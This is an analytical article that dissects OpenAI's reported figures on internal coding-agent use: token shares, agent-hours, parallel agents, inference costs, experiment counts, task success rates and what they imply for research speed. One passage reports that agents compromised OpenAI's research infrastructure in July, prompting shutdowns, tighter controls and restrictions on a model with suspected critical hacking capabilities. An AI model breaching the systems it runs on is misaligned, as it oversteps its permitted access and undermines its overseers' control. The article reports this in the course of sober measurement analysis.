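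These engineers probably gain more from Codex than most of their colleagues, because they know the agent better than anyone and, like Lopopolo's team, work on fairly new code. So the 8.2 percent is more likely above the company average than below, at least for code of this kind.

The study is much less relevant to OpenAI's researchers. They write code too, but a researcher can spend two weeks on an experiment that shows an idea doesn't work, and merge nothing. If an agent cut those two weeks to one, a count of hours in merged pull requests would not reflect the gain. If an agent helped the researcher merge a set of charting tools, the count would go up even if the research went no faster. OpenAI has published separate estimates of how long its agents' research tasks would take a person.

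## Tokens, agent hours and parallel agents

OpenAI's most dramatic figures come from records of how much text its agents generated and how long they ran. These records include work on experiments that failed and led to no merged code.

### Codex's share of tokens

On June 11, 2026, Codex accounted for 99.8 percent of the output tokens that OpenAI's staff generated on Codex and ChatGPT combined, according to Johnston and colleagues. The share was 63.3 percent among organizational users outside the company and 16.5 percent among individual users.

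In its post about the paper, OpenAI also gave a lower figure for its staff, "more than 85%", which is the average of each employee's own Codex share. The 99.8 percent is Codex's share of the company's total tokens, so an employee who generates 100 times as many tokens as a colleague counts 100 times as much.

These figures can be far apart. For example, an engineer might generate 300,000 tokens in a week, all on Codex, while a recruiter generates 2,000, of which 1,400 are on Codex. The average of their Codex shares is 85 percent, but Codex accounts for 99.8 percent of their combined tokens. If the recruiter went back to using only ChatGPT, Codex would still account for 99.3 percent.

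The same gap exists at OpenAI's business customers. The average engineer there generated 26.8 percent of their tokens on Codex, while Codex accounted for 88.3 percent of all tokens generated by engineers. A share of total tokens therefore mostly reflects what the heaviest users do.

### How fast token use grew

The median researcher at OpenAI generated 56 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, counting both products over 28 days. The increase was 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal. The researchers' increase is equivalent to doubling about every 38 days.

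OpenAI published only these multiples, not the token counts behind them. Researchers probably started from a low level, since the median researcher still made only modest use of agents at the start of 2026. Engineers had begun to rely on Codex earlier, which may explain why their use grew less.

Switching from a chatbot to an agent can by itself greatly increase the number of tokens a person uses. If a ChatGPT answer again runs to 500 tokens and a Codex task to 20,000, a lawyer who moves three of her ten requests to Codex goes from 5,000 tokens to 63,500, almost 13 times as many, without making more requests. Johnston and colleagues name this switch and more intensive use later on as causes of the growth. With these invented sizes, moving all ten requests would give a 40-fold rise. The median researcher's use rose by more than that, which would also have required more requests or longer tasks.

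### How long the agents run

Johnston and colleagues also measured how long each person's agents were active in a day. They counted pauses of up to 30 minutes between an agent's responses, when it may be waiting for a command to finish, but removed longer pauses, when it is often waiting for its user. They left out runs launched by batch scripts and counted each turn in full toward the day it began. They added overlapping turns together, so one person's total can exceed 24 hours.

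Suppose Codex works for 10 minutes, waits 25 minutes for tests, works for another 5, waits 20 minutes for the engineer to approve a command, and works 5 more minutes to finish. This counts as 65 minutes of running time, although Codex worked for only 20. If the tests had taken 40 minutes, the rule would remove that pause and the total would drop to 40 minutes, even though the job took longer.

On June 11, a Thursday, the median employee who used Codex had it running for 2.5 hours. The 99th percentile was about 71 hours, equivalent to roughly three agents running for 24 hours, and had risen by nearly 88 percent since April 7. Running time grew by a larger percentage among lighter users, but the paper still describes the median employee's use of agents as intermittent.

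OpenAI's post presents these running times under the heading "Agents work longer hours on harder tasks", but its evidence about harder tasks comes from the task-length classifier, which covers only individual users outside OpenAI (0.1 percent of those who allow the company to train models on their data). The share of these users who made at least one request that the classifier rated at an hour or more of an experienced person's time rose from 35.4 percent in December 2025 to 70.2 percent in May 2026. For requests rated at eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1 to 25.6 percent. The longer running times of OpenAI's staff could therefore come from harder tasks or just from more tasks.

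### Several agents at once

At OpenAI, 28.6 percent of Codex users ran five or more agents at the same time at some point in the week before June 11, and 10.7 percent never ran more than one at a time. Outside the company, about two thirds of users never ran more than one at a time.

Johnston and colleagues count agents as simultaneous if their turns are in separate threads and overlap for at least 30 seconds. Each person's figure is their peak for the week. An employee who runs five agents at once on Monday morning and doesn't use Codex again that week counts the same as one who keeps five running every day. Five agents running at once would reach the median running time of 2.5 hours in half an hour.

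Staff can also start agents with little effort. A "skill" is a set of saved instructions that Codex can reuse, for example for a weekly report. In one week in June, 96.2 percent of OpenAI's Codex users used at least one skill, compared with 30.4 percent of organizational users and 25.7 percent of individual users.

OpenAI's two reports on its research organization use a threshold of four parallel agents. The September report takes each researcher's daily peak and counts "subagents", the helpers that an agent starts by itself. By October, more than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The June share was less than half as large, but it covered all staff and used a higher threshold, so the two can't be compared directly. A researcher can reach four agents with a single request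 if the agent that receives it starts three subagents.

### What the researchers' usage would cost

In September, OpenAI reported that its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day by mid-August. Inference is the running of a trained model, and OpenAI valued it at API prices, the list prices that outside developers pay to use its models in their own software. Researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day. The average was therefore at least $940 a day, even if everyone below the median used nothing.

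The November report contains much higher figures for October:

| Measure | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median usage per researcher per day, at API prices | over $600 | $2,400 |
| Heavy users, at API prices | over $7,000 (90th percentile) | up to $23,000 |
| Agent running time | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day |

The $23,000 comes from the article by Udinmwen, and the other October figures from The Rundown AI.

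The median quadrupled in about two months. This agrees with Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, which values researchers' usage at API prices. Its breakpoint fits allow the growth rate to change at some date, and the monthly doubling is the recent rate. Such growth can't last long, because after another year the median researcher would be using nearly $10 million of inference a day.

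Part of a rise in the dollar value of usage can also come from researchers switching to a more expensive model. If the new model costs twice as much per token, the value doubles even if they generate the same number of tokens.

#### List prices and real costs

Some press coverage treated these values as money spent. TechRadar's headline for Udinmwen's article referred to "$23,000 a day in coding-agent compute bills". In September, Kelly (2026) had described the usage as "a price the company appears willing to pay" in *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*.

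But OpenAI doesn't pay list price for its own models. Its direct cost is the computing, which should be less than the list price if the API is priced to make a profit. If running the models costs a third of the list price, the median researcher's $2,400 costs OpenAI $800. When computing power is scarce, $2,400 is arguably the better estimate, because chips that run agents for staff can't serve paying customers at the same time, and OpenAI gives up revenue closer to the list price.

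The same problem affects any comparison with salaries. In the November report, OpenAI compared agent usage with the cost of human labor and placed the comparison under "Inputs". At list prices, the median researcher's usage over 250 working days would cost $150,000 at the August rate and $600,000 at the October rate, which is as much as a very good salary. At a third of the list price, usage at the October rate would cost $200,000. A company choosing between more agents and more staff would need to know which amount it actually pays.

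In an OpenAI survey of 101 staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. The trade was hypothetical, and it is easier to give up colleagues in a survey than in practice. Still, the result shows that many of them value the agents highly.

### What an agent-workday is

In mid-August, the research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, the figure that attracted the most attention. Before June, its agents' total running time had been less than its staff's total working time.

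An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so 3.1 of them are 24.8 agent-hours, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculated. If the agents ran only on weekdays, one agent per researcher, running day and night, could supply about that much. If the work were spread over all seven days of the week, it would take about three quarters of an agent per researcher.

The 24.8 hours probably include subagents. OpenAI mentions them only in connection with its chart of parallel agents, but eWeek, citing the publication MLQ, reports that the 3.1 figure includes them. If a researcher asks why a training run failed, and the agent starts four subagents that each search different logs for half an hour, the subagents add two hours of running time. If the main agent's wait also counts, as it would under the June paper's rule, the total is two and a half hours for a question that took half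 an hour to answer.

#### A high total with a low median

The 3.1 is a total for the whole organization divided by its human workdays, and a few people can account for most of it. Imagine ten researchers whose agents run for the following numbers of hours on one day:

2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 10, 20, 60 and 136

The sum is 248 hours, or 24.8 per researcher, which is exactly 3.1 agent-workdays. But the median researcher's agents ran for 5.5 hours, less than one agent-workday, and the two heaviest users account for 79 percent of the total. If the heaviest user doubled their usage and the other nine didn't change theirs, the organization's average would rise from 3.1 to 4.8.

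OpenAI's spending figures suggest that its real distribution was also very uneven, since a researcher at the 90th percentile used almost 12 times as much as the median researcher. But by October, heavy use had spread beyond a small group. The median had quadrupled, and most researchers had at least four agents running at once at some point on a typical day.

#### The rise to 5.7

The 5.7 agent-workdays reported for October equal 45.6 agent-hours a day for each researcher. The Rundown AI calls this an elevenfold increase, so the starting level must have been about half an agent-workday.

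Running time clearly rose between August and October, but the size of the increase depends on how OpenAI counted weekends. The August figure, 3.1, is per human workday. If the October figure, 5.7, is too, running time rose by 84 percent. But the October figure may be an average over all seven days of the week, in which case it corresponds to about 8 agent-workdays per human workday in a five-day week.

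### Why more agent work can mean the same results

Tokens, running time and spending are inputs to research. In a July note on measuring agents, METR (2026) separated evidence about AI's contribution to research inputs from evidence about how fast models improve. It added that working out how much of the improvement is due to AI also requires estimating the contributions of human research and of the computing power used for training.

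Inputs can grow for reasons that have little to do with results. A model that reasons longer before each step generates more tokens, whether or not its answers improve. Failed attempts count in full, including those of an agent stuck in a loop, rerunning the same failing test. Without usage limits, OpenAI's staff have little reason to stop an agent that might still produce something.

Waiting can also add a lot of running time. Suppose an agent watches a training run for 12 hours overnight, and each check takes one minute. If it checks every 20 minutes, the pauses are short enough to count under the June paper's rule, so all 12 hours count, or 1.5 agent-workdays. If it checks every 40 minutes, only the checks count, about 18 minutes in all. OpenAI hasn't explained how it treated pauses in the 3.1 figure. It reported that researchers' use of agents to monitor runs had grown notably since January.

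Agent-workdays and token counts can even fall because the tools have improved. A model that works twice as fast finishes the same task in half the running time, and one that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer tokens.

### The reading that research had tripled

Fortune (2026) quoted the 3.1 figure as one of the "striking details" about how AI was accelerating OpenAI's research. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, noted that the figure sounds close to a claim that research had become three times faster, but argued that the data don't support this. The investor Tunguz said "the market" had read it as a threefold speedup.

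Tunguz compares the agents to a second and third shift in a factory. Adding two shifts triples the hours the machines run, but output triples only if the night shifts produce as much usable work as the day shift. He doubts that they do, and describes engineers having to sort through the output of robots that ran all night with a "50% scrap rate".

The threefold reading would be wrong even if an hour of agent time were worth an hour of a researcher's time. The people are still working too, so the organization would be doing 4.1 days' work for every human workday. If the people now spend part of their day checking what the agents did, they have less time for their own research.

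OpenAI has contributed to the confusion. *The work now within reach*, its essay on the business case for AI, gives the 3.1 figure shortly after saying that researchers contribute code faster and run more experiments. The figure appears in a passage on how more capable models make more work worth doing. A business reader could easily mistake the figure, which measures how much agent time the company used, for a return on its spending.

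An agent-hour can also replace more than one hour of human work. Lopopolo estimated that a code reorganization would take him three weeks, or 120 working hours. Codex took three or four days. If it ran around the clock, that was 72 to 96 agent-hours, each replacing between 1.25 and 1.7 hours of his work. An agent that spends the night repeating a failed test replaces no human work.

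## Experiments, code and task success in the research organization

Besides running time and spending, OpenAI's September and November 2026 reports count some of its research organization's output: experiments, lines of code and tasks that agents completed successfully.

In September, OpenAI described AI research as a chain of steps that ends with an improvement in one of its main models. Researchers design the improvement, write tests to judge it and software to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behavior during training, and add the ideas that work to a main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. Experiments and code each cover only part of this chain.

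### Experiments per active experimenter

The number of experiments per "active experimenter" rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. An active experimenter is presumably someone who ran at least one experiment in the period.

Fortune reported the record as experiments "per researcher", which is different from experiments per active experimenter. If 60 of 100 researchers run 10 experiments each in one month and 40 run 14 each in the next, experiments per active experimenter rise by 40 percent, but the total falls from 600 to 560 and the number per researcher falls from 6 to 5.6. The average per active experimenter can also fall while the total grows. If agents help 20 newcomers run two experiments each while the original 60 still run 10 each, the total rises from 600 to 640 but the average drops from 10 to 8.

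OpenAI noted that the increase is correlated with the adoption of Codex, and that its available computing power has also grown a lot since 2025. eWeek concluded that this makes the agents' contribution hard to isolate. With twice as many chips, researchers could run more experiments even if each one took them as much effort as before. If all the chips are already in use, an agent that sets up experiments faster lengthens the queue without increasing the number of experiments run.

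The record also came in a month when OpenAI was restricting some of its training. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter controls. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success, on its latest models intended for release. On August 7 it added restrictions for a model called Astra, because early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking capabilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell a further 59.2 percent. Use for other models rose 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop.

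These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of this computing power, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent. So the August restrictions mostly changed what researchers used the chips for. That could have increased the number of experiments. If an experiment on a smaller model needs a tenth of the chips, canceling one Astra experiment frees enough computing power for ten smaller ones.

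Some of the August experiments may also have been tests of the new controls. Between July 20 and August 6, such tests used most of the computing power in Astra-class reinforcement learning. OpenAI doesn't say whether it counted them. But the restrictions can't explain the increase earlier in the year. More chips and better agents are likelier causes.

### Lines of code changed

OpenAI wrote in September that its researchers were contributing code faster, and its November report counts the lines they changed. Such counts are especially hard to interpret in research, where much of the code is written to test whether an idea works. If a researcher has agents write 2,000 lines for each of five ideas and four fail, she has added 10,000 lines and found one improvement, which might be a change to a single setting. If she had thought for longer and tried only the best idea, she would have found the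 same improvement with 2,000 lines.

The number of changed lines of code can rise quickly without a similar rise in finished work. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, agents increased changed lines far more than releases. Nobody has published a similar comparison for research code, but there is little reason to expect lines to be a better guide to finished work there.

### Fewer questions in the help channel

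OpenAI also counted daily posts in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help. The number fell in 2026. As far as the company knows, the questions didn't move to another channel staffed by people.

Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments also noticed that fewer people came. One team stopped holding office hours and now spends the time improving its systems. Colleagues told OpenAI that agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure.

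The decline in questions is better evidence of a real benefit than most activity figures, because it shows people no longer doing something they used to do. When an agent explains why a job crashed, the researcher doesn't have to wait for a colleague, and the colleague can keep working. The decline is more striking because experiments per active experimenter were increasing, which should have led to more questions.

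The measure is still indirect. OpenAI counted only top-level posts, which are new questions, and not replies. If agents now answer the easy questions, the remaining ones are probably harder, so if the number of posts fell by half, the time experts spend on them might fall by much less. The count also misses any questions researchers ask colleagues in private messages. An agent's wrong answer doesn't show up in the channel unless the researcher later asks a person there.

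### What the agents' tokens went to

To find out what kinds of work researchers delegate to coding agents, OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens using a scheme from Epoch AI. The scheme divides AI research and development into six phases and is inspired by O*NET, a long-established system for classifying all kinds of work. The examples in the last column follow one invented project, a filter that removes low-quality text from training data.

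| Phase | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | what to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | choosing to work on a filter at all |
| Design | research ideas and engineering specifications | working out which texts to remove |
| Build | code and datasets | writing the filter and cleaning the data |
| Run | training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models | training a small model on the cleaned data |
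| Analyze | experiments, models, deployment, outside work | comparing it with a model trained on the old data |
| Communicate | findings, feedback, status, decisions | writing up the result for colleagues |

If an agent generates 50,000 tokens writing the filter and 3,000 comparing the two models, the 50,000 count toward "build" and the 3,000 toward "analyze". OpenAI doesn't say how it assigned the labels or how often they were wrong.

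Every category of research activity grew between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. Technical help and the monitoring of training runs grew notably. The growth in technical help fits the decline in the help channel, and because the two measures come from separate records, together they are fairly good evidence that agents took over many of the questions staff had asked in that channel.

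High-level planning remained a very small fraction of the agents' output, partly because people still do it. OpenAI says its staff set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

Another reason is that the share is measured in tokens, and a decision takes far less text than the work that follows from it. Suppose a researcher asks an agent which of three filters to try, gets a 1,000-token answer, and then has the agent build the filter with 199,000 tokens. Planning was one of her two requests but only 0.5 percent of the tokens. Researchers may also discuss plans with ChatGPT or with each other, which data on coding agents would miss. The small share therefore shows that planning takes up little of the agents' work, but it is much weaker evidence of how much they influence plans.

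An activity can grow rapidly and still account for a small share of tokens. If total tokens rise 20-fold and planning tokens rise tenfold, planning's share halves.

### Where researchers directed their own effort

In the November report's section on how researchers allocate their time, OpenAI classified their contributions by research area and converted them into workweeks. Contributions to "Safety & Alignment" rose by 77 percent from January through September, the largest absolute increase of any area it tracked, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

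The area with the largest absolute increase may not have grown the fastest. If safety work went from 100 workweeks to 177 while a smaller area went from 20 to 60, safety would have gained more workweeks, but the smaller area would have tripled. The 77 percent increase also doesn't show that safety received a larger share of the company's attention, because the whole research organization may have grown.

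OpenAI calls the tally a proxy for where researchers directed their effort, not a full count of their hours. It linked the increase to new hires, staff moving into safety work, and the aftermath of a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. None of these reasons involves agents saving time. Because the tally sorts effort by subject, it also can't show whether researchers now spend less of their day writing code and more checking what agents wrote.

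### How OpenAI judges whether a task succeeded

In the September report, OpenAI suggested that success rates on researchers' tasks could be more useful than counts of code, because they relate more directly to research progress. It added that these success rates are complex to develop and validate.

OpenAI calculated these figures with an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that examines a coding session. It judges whether the coding agent did what the researcher asked and whether a person had to intervene, and estimates how long the task would have taken a person. OpenAI uses the estimated time as a stand-in for difficulty and groups tasks into bands, such as two to four hours.

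OpenAI's charts cover only tasks for which it could find a "ground truth outcome", meaning evidence of what happened. For example, if a researcher asks an agent to repair a crashing data loader, the evidence might be that the next training run gets past the point where it used to crash. If she closes the session and never mentions the loader again, there may be too little evidence for the classifier to label the repair a success or a failure. OpenAI left out such uncertain cases, along with any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

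On this basis, success rates generally rose between January and July in several of the difficulty bands.

#### How leaving out uncertain cases can change the rate

The Rundown AI pointed out that leaving out uncertain outcomes limits how broadly readers can interpret the charts. Suppose, for example, that researchers delegate 100 tasks in the spring, and the agents complete 30 and fail at 70. The classifier can judge all of them, so the success rate is 30 percent. In the autumn the agents do equally well, but researchers now run so many sessions that they abandon 35 of the 70 failed tasks without comment. The classifier marks those 35 as uncertain, and the success rate becomes 30 out of 65, or 46 percent.

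The published rate could also be too low, if the classifier drops more successes than failures. A failed run often ends with a clear error message, while a correct analysis may leave no evidence beyond the researcher's silence. Readers could put limits on the error if they knew how many cases were uncertain. In the autumn example, the true rate must be between 30 percent, if all 35 uncertain tasks failed, and 65 percent, if they all succeeded.

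Errors in the time estimates can also affect the success rates. Each band spans only a factor of two, less than the typical gap between the highest and lowest model estimates in Epoch AI's study. If a classifier increasingly overestimated how long tasks take, easier tasks would move into the two-to-four-hour band and raise that band's success rate.

### Success without human help

In November, OpenAI used an updated method to estimate how often agents complete tasks without any human intervention. EconoTimes and The Rundown AI report the same figures:

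| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. Chance is unlikely to explain this. Even if each of the four figures came from only 50 sessions, the minimum for the September charts, the 22-point rise from 13 to 35 percent would have a margin of error of about 16 points.

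The figures exclude tasks that agents completed with human help. In September, OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If that applied in March, agents completed more than 26 percent of such tasks with or without help, more than twice the unassisted rate. This is only a rough estimate, because the two reports used different methods.

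Researchers sometimes intervene when an agent would have succeeded without help. Suppose a researcher watching an agent tells it to use the newer version of a dataset, which it was about to find anyway. The task counts as assisted. A few months later she is running four agents at once and has no time to watch, so the agent finds the dataset by itself and the task counts as an unassisted success. The unassisted success rate has gone up because she supervises the agent less, which does save her some time, but the agent is no better than before.

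Even when an agent completes a task "without intervention," a researcher still has to describe the task and check the result. If each takes half an hour, an agent that completes a task that would have taken her three hours saves her two, and one that fails wastes an hour of her time. At a success rate of 46 percent, ten such tasks would save about 9 hours and waste about 5.

#### Easier tasks or better agents

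OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise may not be due only to better agents. Such a change could matter a lot because success rates varied widely by type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users.

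If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, and 10 percent of the tasks were monitoring, the overall success rate would be about 30 percent. If they then learned what agents are good at and raised the share of monitoring to 39 percent, the rate would reach 46 percent without any improvement in the agents.

The mix of tasks probably did shift somewhat toward easier work, since monitoring was one of the activities that grew notably between January and August. But this shift is unlikely to explain the whole increase in the success rate. The March rate of 23 percent was lower than even the later rate for inference code. If the agents had been as good in March as they were in the autumn, almost all the work researchers gave them in March would have had to be at least as hard as inference code. The models also improved during those months, and most researchers presumably tried to hand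 over harder work as the agents got better, which would pull the rate down. Better agents are therefore probably the main cause of the rise.

OpenAI could test this by giving old and new agents the same fixed set of past research tasks. The set would gradually stop resembling current work, but nobody could improve the result by choosing easier tasks.

#### Monitoring and inference code

The 79 percent for monitoring is hard to interpret without knowing how often something went wrong. If 80 of 100 training runs are healthy, an agent that always reports "no problem" is right 80 percent of the time but useless. OpenAI's agents are surely better than that, or researchers would not have given them more of this work. But a useful measure would show separately how many real problems they caught and how many false alarms they raised.

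The low rate for inference code more plausibly reflects the difficulty of the work. Such code has to give correct results and run fast on many chips at once, and a mistake may not show up until the system is under heavy load. An engineer would also want to check each step, which by itself lowers the share of tasks that agents complete without intervention.

Udinmwen's TechRadar summary of the report states that agents fail at 75 percent of complex inference coding tasks. That goes further than OpenAI's estimate that they succeeded on 25 percent without human help. The other 75 percent would include tasks that an agent completed after an engineer corrected it once.

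#### What share of the work agents do

A success rate also doesn't show how much of the organization's work researchers delegate to agents. If a researcher gives an agent two three-hour tasks in a 40-hour week and one succeeds, the success rate is 50 percent, but the agent has done only three hours' worth of her work.

Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, has published a figure closer to that share. According to The Rundown AI, it estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The index weights tasks by how long people would work on them. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the figure can include work done with human help, which OpenAI's unassisted rate excludes. Claude itself produced some of the ratings. The two companies' figures therefore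 can't show whose agents are better.

### What the researchers think

For the November report, OpenAI also interviewed researchers. In its survey, the median respondent would trade 40 percent of their team's headcount for frontier agents and, in a second proposed trade, would give up 30 percent of the team's computing power.

Taken at face value, these answers mean the typical respondent would rather lose 30 percent of the team's people than 30 percent of its chips. That fits OpenAI's view that computing power limits its research and may limit it more as other bottlenecks ease. But "40 percent of headcount" could mean very different things to a team of five and a team of 50.

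In interviews, however, researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", as Lopopolo's team had. These complaints are more credible than the praise because OpenAI published them even though it sells the product. The success rates can miss such problems. A classifier can confirm that an analysis script ran and produced a chart, but it may not detect that the chart compares the wrong two models, or that the code will be difficult for the next person to change.

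Interviewees credited people with the sample of ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. For a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining. This is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

This is testimony about a selected set of ideas, and it is often hard to say who first had an idea that came out of a long exchange. "Helped to generate" could mean that Codex proposed the insight or that it ran the analysis in which a person noticed it. Still, the testimony suggests that agents were starting to contribute to the part of research where they had been weakest. Such a change would barely show up in OpenAI's classification of tokens, because an important idea may take up only a few hundred tokens.

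## What the figures imply about the speed of OpenAI's research

A 70 percent increase in pull requests would mean 70 percent faster research only if several other things were true. The extra pull requests would have to mean that coding takes less time, which holds only in part, since Codex probably caused only some of the increase. Coding would also have to take up most of a researcher's time, and researchers would need enough chips to test what they write. The work would then have to produce better models, or the same models sooner.

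### Speeding up one part of a job

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that making one part of a computer's work faster helps little if the rest takes as long as before. The same arithmetic applies to people. If a share p of a job's time goes to coding, and coding becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1−p) + p/s)

Here 1−p is the time for everything else, which stays the same, and p/s is the time that coding now takes.

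Suppose a researcher spends 30 percent of a 40-hour week on coding, and coding becomes 1.7 times as fast. Both numbers are illustrative, since the 30 percent is a guess and the 1.7 comes from counting every extra pull request as time saved. Her 12 hours of coding shrink to about 7 and the other 28 hours don't change, so she finishes the week's work in about 35 hours, which makes her about 1.14 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, she would still need the other 28 hours, so she could be at most 1.43 times as fast.

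The result depends heavily on how much of the job is coding:

| Share of time spent coding | Coding 1.7 times as fast | Coding 5 times as fast | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 1.14 | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| 50 percent | 1.26 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 80 percent | 1.49 | 2.78 | 5 |

If Codex made coding only 20 to 50 percent faster in autumn 2025, the researcher in the example would have become 5 to 11 percent faster overall. Code output has grown much more since then. A commenter on the forum LessWrong (*Grendel1209's Shortform*, 2026) read a chart in OpenAI's November report as showing roughly an eightfold rise in lines of code per contributor, but doubted that lines track productivity closely. If coding had become eight times as fast, the researcher would be 36 percent faster overall by the same formula.

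Each further gain in coding speed also matters less than the one before. After the first speed-up, coding takes only 20 percent of the researcher's time, so speeding it up by another factor of 1.7 would make the researcher just 9 percent faster overall. OpenAI described the same effect in September, writing that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

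### Why the gain could be larger

Agents at OpenAI now do much more than write code. They also watch training runs and explain why jobs crash, so the share of work that they speed up is larger than the share spent on coding. Here is an invented week for the same researcher:

| Work | Hours before | Hours with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 12 | 4 |
| Watching runs and fixing crashes | 8 | 2 |
| Analyzing results | 8 | 5 |
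| Choosing ideas, reading, meetings | 12 | 12 |
| Checking the agents' work | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 40 | 26 |

She is now 1.54 times as fast, including the time she spends checking. If agents had only tripled her coding speed and needed no checking, she would be 1.25 times as fast.

The formula also treats her list of tasks as fixed, but people try different experiments when code takes less time to write. Suppose she has ten ideas for filtering training data, and each takes three days to program by hand. She would probably discuss them with colleagues and program the two that look best. If an agent can program all ten in a week, she can test them all, and the best may be one she would have dropped. In that case, finding it benefits her more than the hours saved on programming the first two.

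In such a case 1.43 is no longer a limit. Suppose the value of her work equals code^0.3 × other work^0.7, so more code can partly make up for less of everything else. If she still spends 12 hours a week on code but coding is ten times as fast, the value of her work doubles. The formula gives only 1.37 because it measures the gain on her old tasks. Cunningham and Whitfill prove that this is a lower bound on the gain in value if she divides her time sensibly. How well code can replace thought in AI research is unknown. In ordinary software, Demirer and colleagues found that code was a poor substitute for human effort.

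Gains can also compound, because a better model speeds up work on its successor. Suppose a generation of models takes six months at the starting speed, and each generation makes work on the next 1.14 times faster than work on the one before. Four generations then take about 20 months instead of 24. But by the fourth, research is 1.48 times as fast as at the start, which is more than faster coding alone could achieve on the same tasks. For the gains to keep compounding, agents have to take over other kinds of work.

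People disagree about whether they will. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* identifies the best agents' poor performance on such research as an unresolved bottleneck, but leaves open whether AI must overcome it to improve itself. METR examined how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic and, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. METR's report is not about OpenAI, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

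### Chips as a second input

A researcher who writes code faster still has to wait for chips to run her experiments. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple model to show how much this matters. The piece is about Anthropic, and Cotra, who works at METR, wrote it in a personal capacity.

In her model, progress comes from more computing power for training and from better methods that get more out of the same computing power. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and chips for experiments. If labor and chips matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of their product. Making researchers four times as fast without giving them more chips would therefore only double the rate at which they find better methods.

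The table applies this model to the earlier example. Its last row uses Cotra's assumptions, which imply that better methods account for half to two thirds of normal progress.

| Step | Times as fast |
|---|---|
| Coding | 1.7 |
| All of the researchers' work, if coding is 30 percent | 1.14 |
| Discovery of better methods, with no additional chips | 1.07 |
| Progress of the models | 1.03 to 1.05 |

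So coding that is 70 percent faster would speed up progress by 3 to 5 percent. These inputs are again illustrative, and weighting labor and chips equally is a convenient assumption. Chips matter less if good researchers can learn as much from smaller experiments, and more if every important idea needs a large test.

Cotra runs the calculation in reverse. She estimates that to double the overall pace of progress, AI would initially have to make researchers' labor four to nine times as productive. The requirement would then rise to perhaps ten times, because the easy ideas would run out sooner and the human workforce wouldn't grow any faster to compensate. She calls this very uncertain. By Amdahl's formula, a tenfold gain on a fixed list of tasks requires agents to speed up at least 90 percent of the work, so for a large effect on progress they would have to speed up much more than coding.

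Something other than code may be limiting OpenAI's research. In the company's own data, code per contributor and token use rose steeply, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost leveled out, according to Grendel1209. A shortage of chips would produce this pattern. But researchers may also have moved to larger experiments or used the additional code to choose better ones, in which case the number of experiments would understate their progress.

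### A measure in dollars

METR wrote in its July note on measuring agents that code production is difficult to map onto research productivity. Anthropic had reported that one of its models increased merged lines of code eightfold, while its staff reported a productivity gain of around fourfold from the same model. METR advised caution about the fourfold figure too.

It proposed a different measure, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which people and agents achieve the same improvement on a given problem. The budget covers wages, running the agents and the chips for experiments, so an agent that writes code cheaply can still do badly if it wastes chips.

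For example, suppose people can make a program 1 percent faster for every $2,500 spent, and an agent makes quick progress before it runs out of ideas:

| Budget | Improvement by people | Improvement by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.4 percent | 0.8 percent |
| $3,000 | 1.2 percent | 1.2 percent |
| $10,000 | 4 percent | 1.4 percent |

The agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000. A company with less than that to spend on the problem should use the agent, and one with more would do better to pay people.

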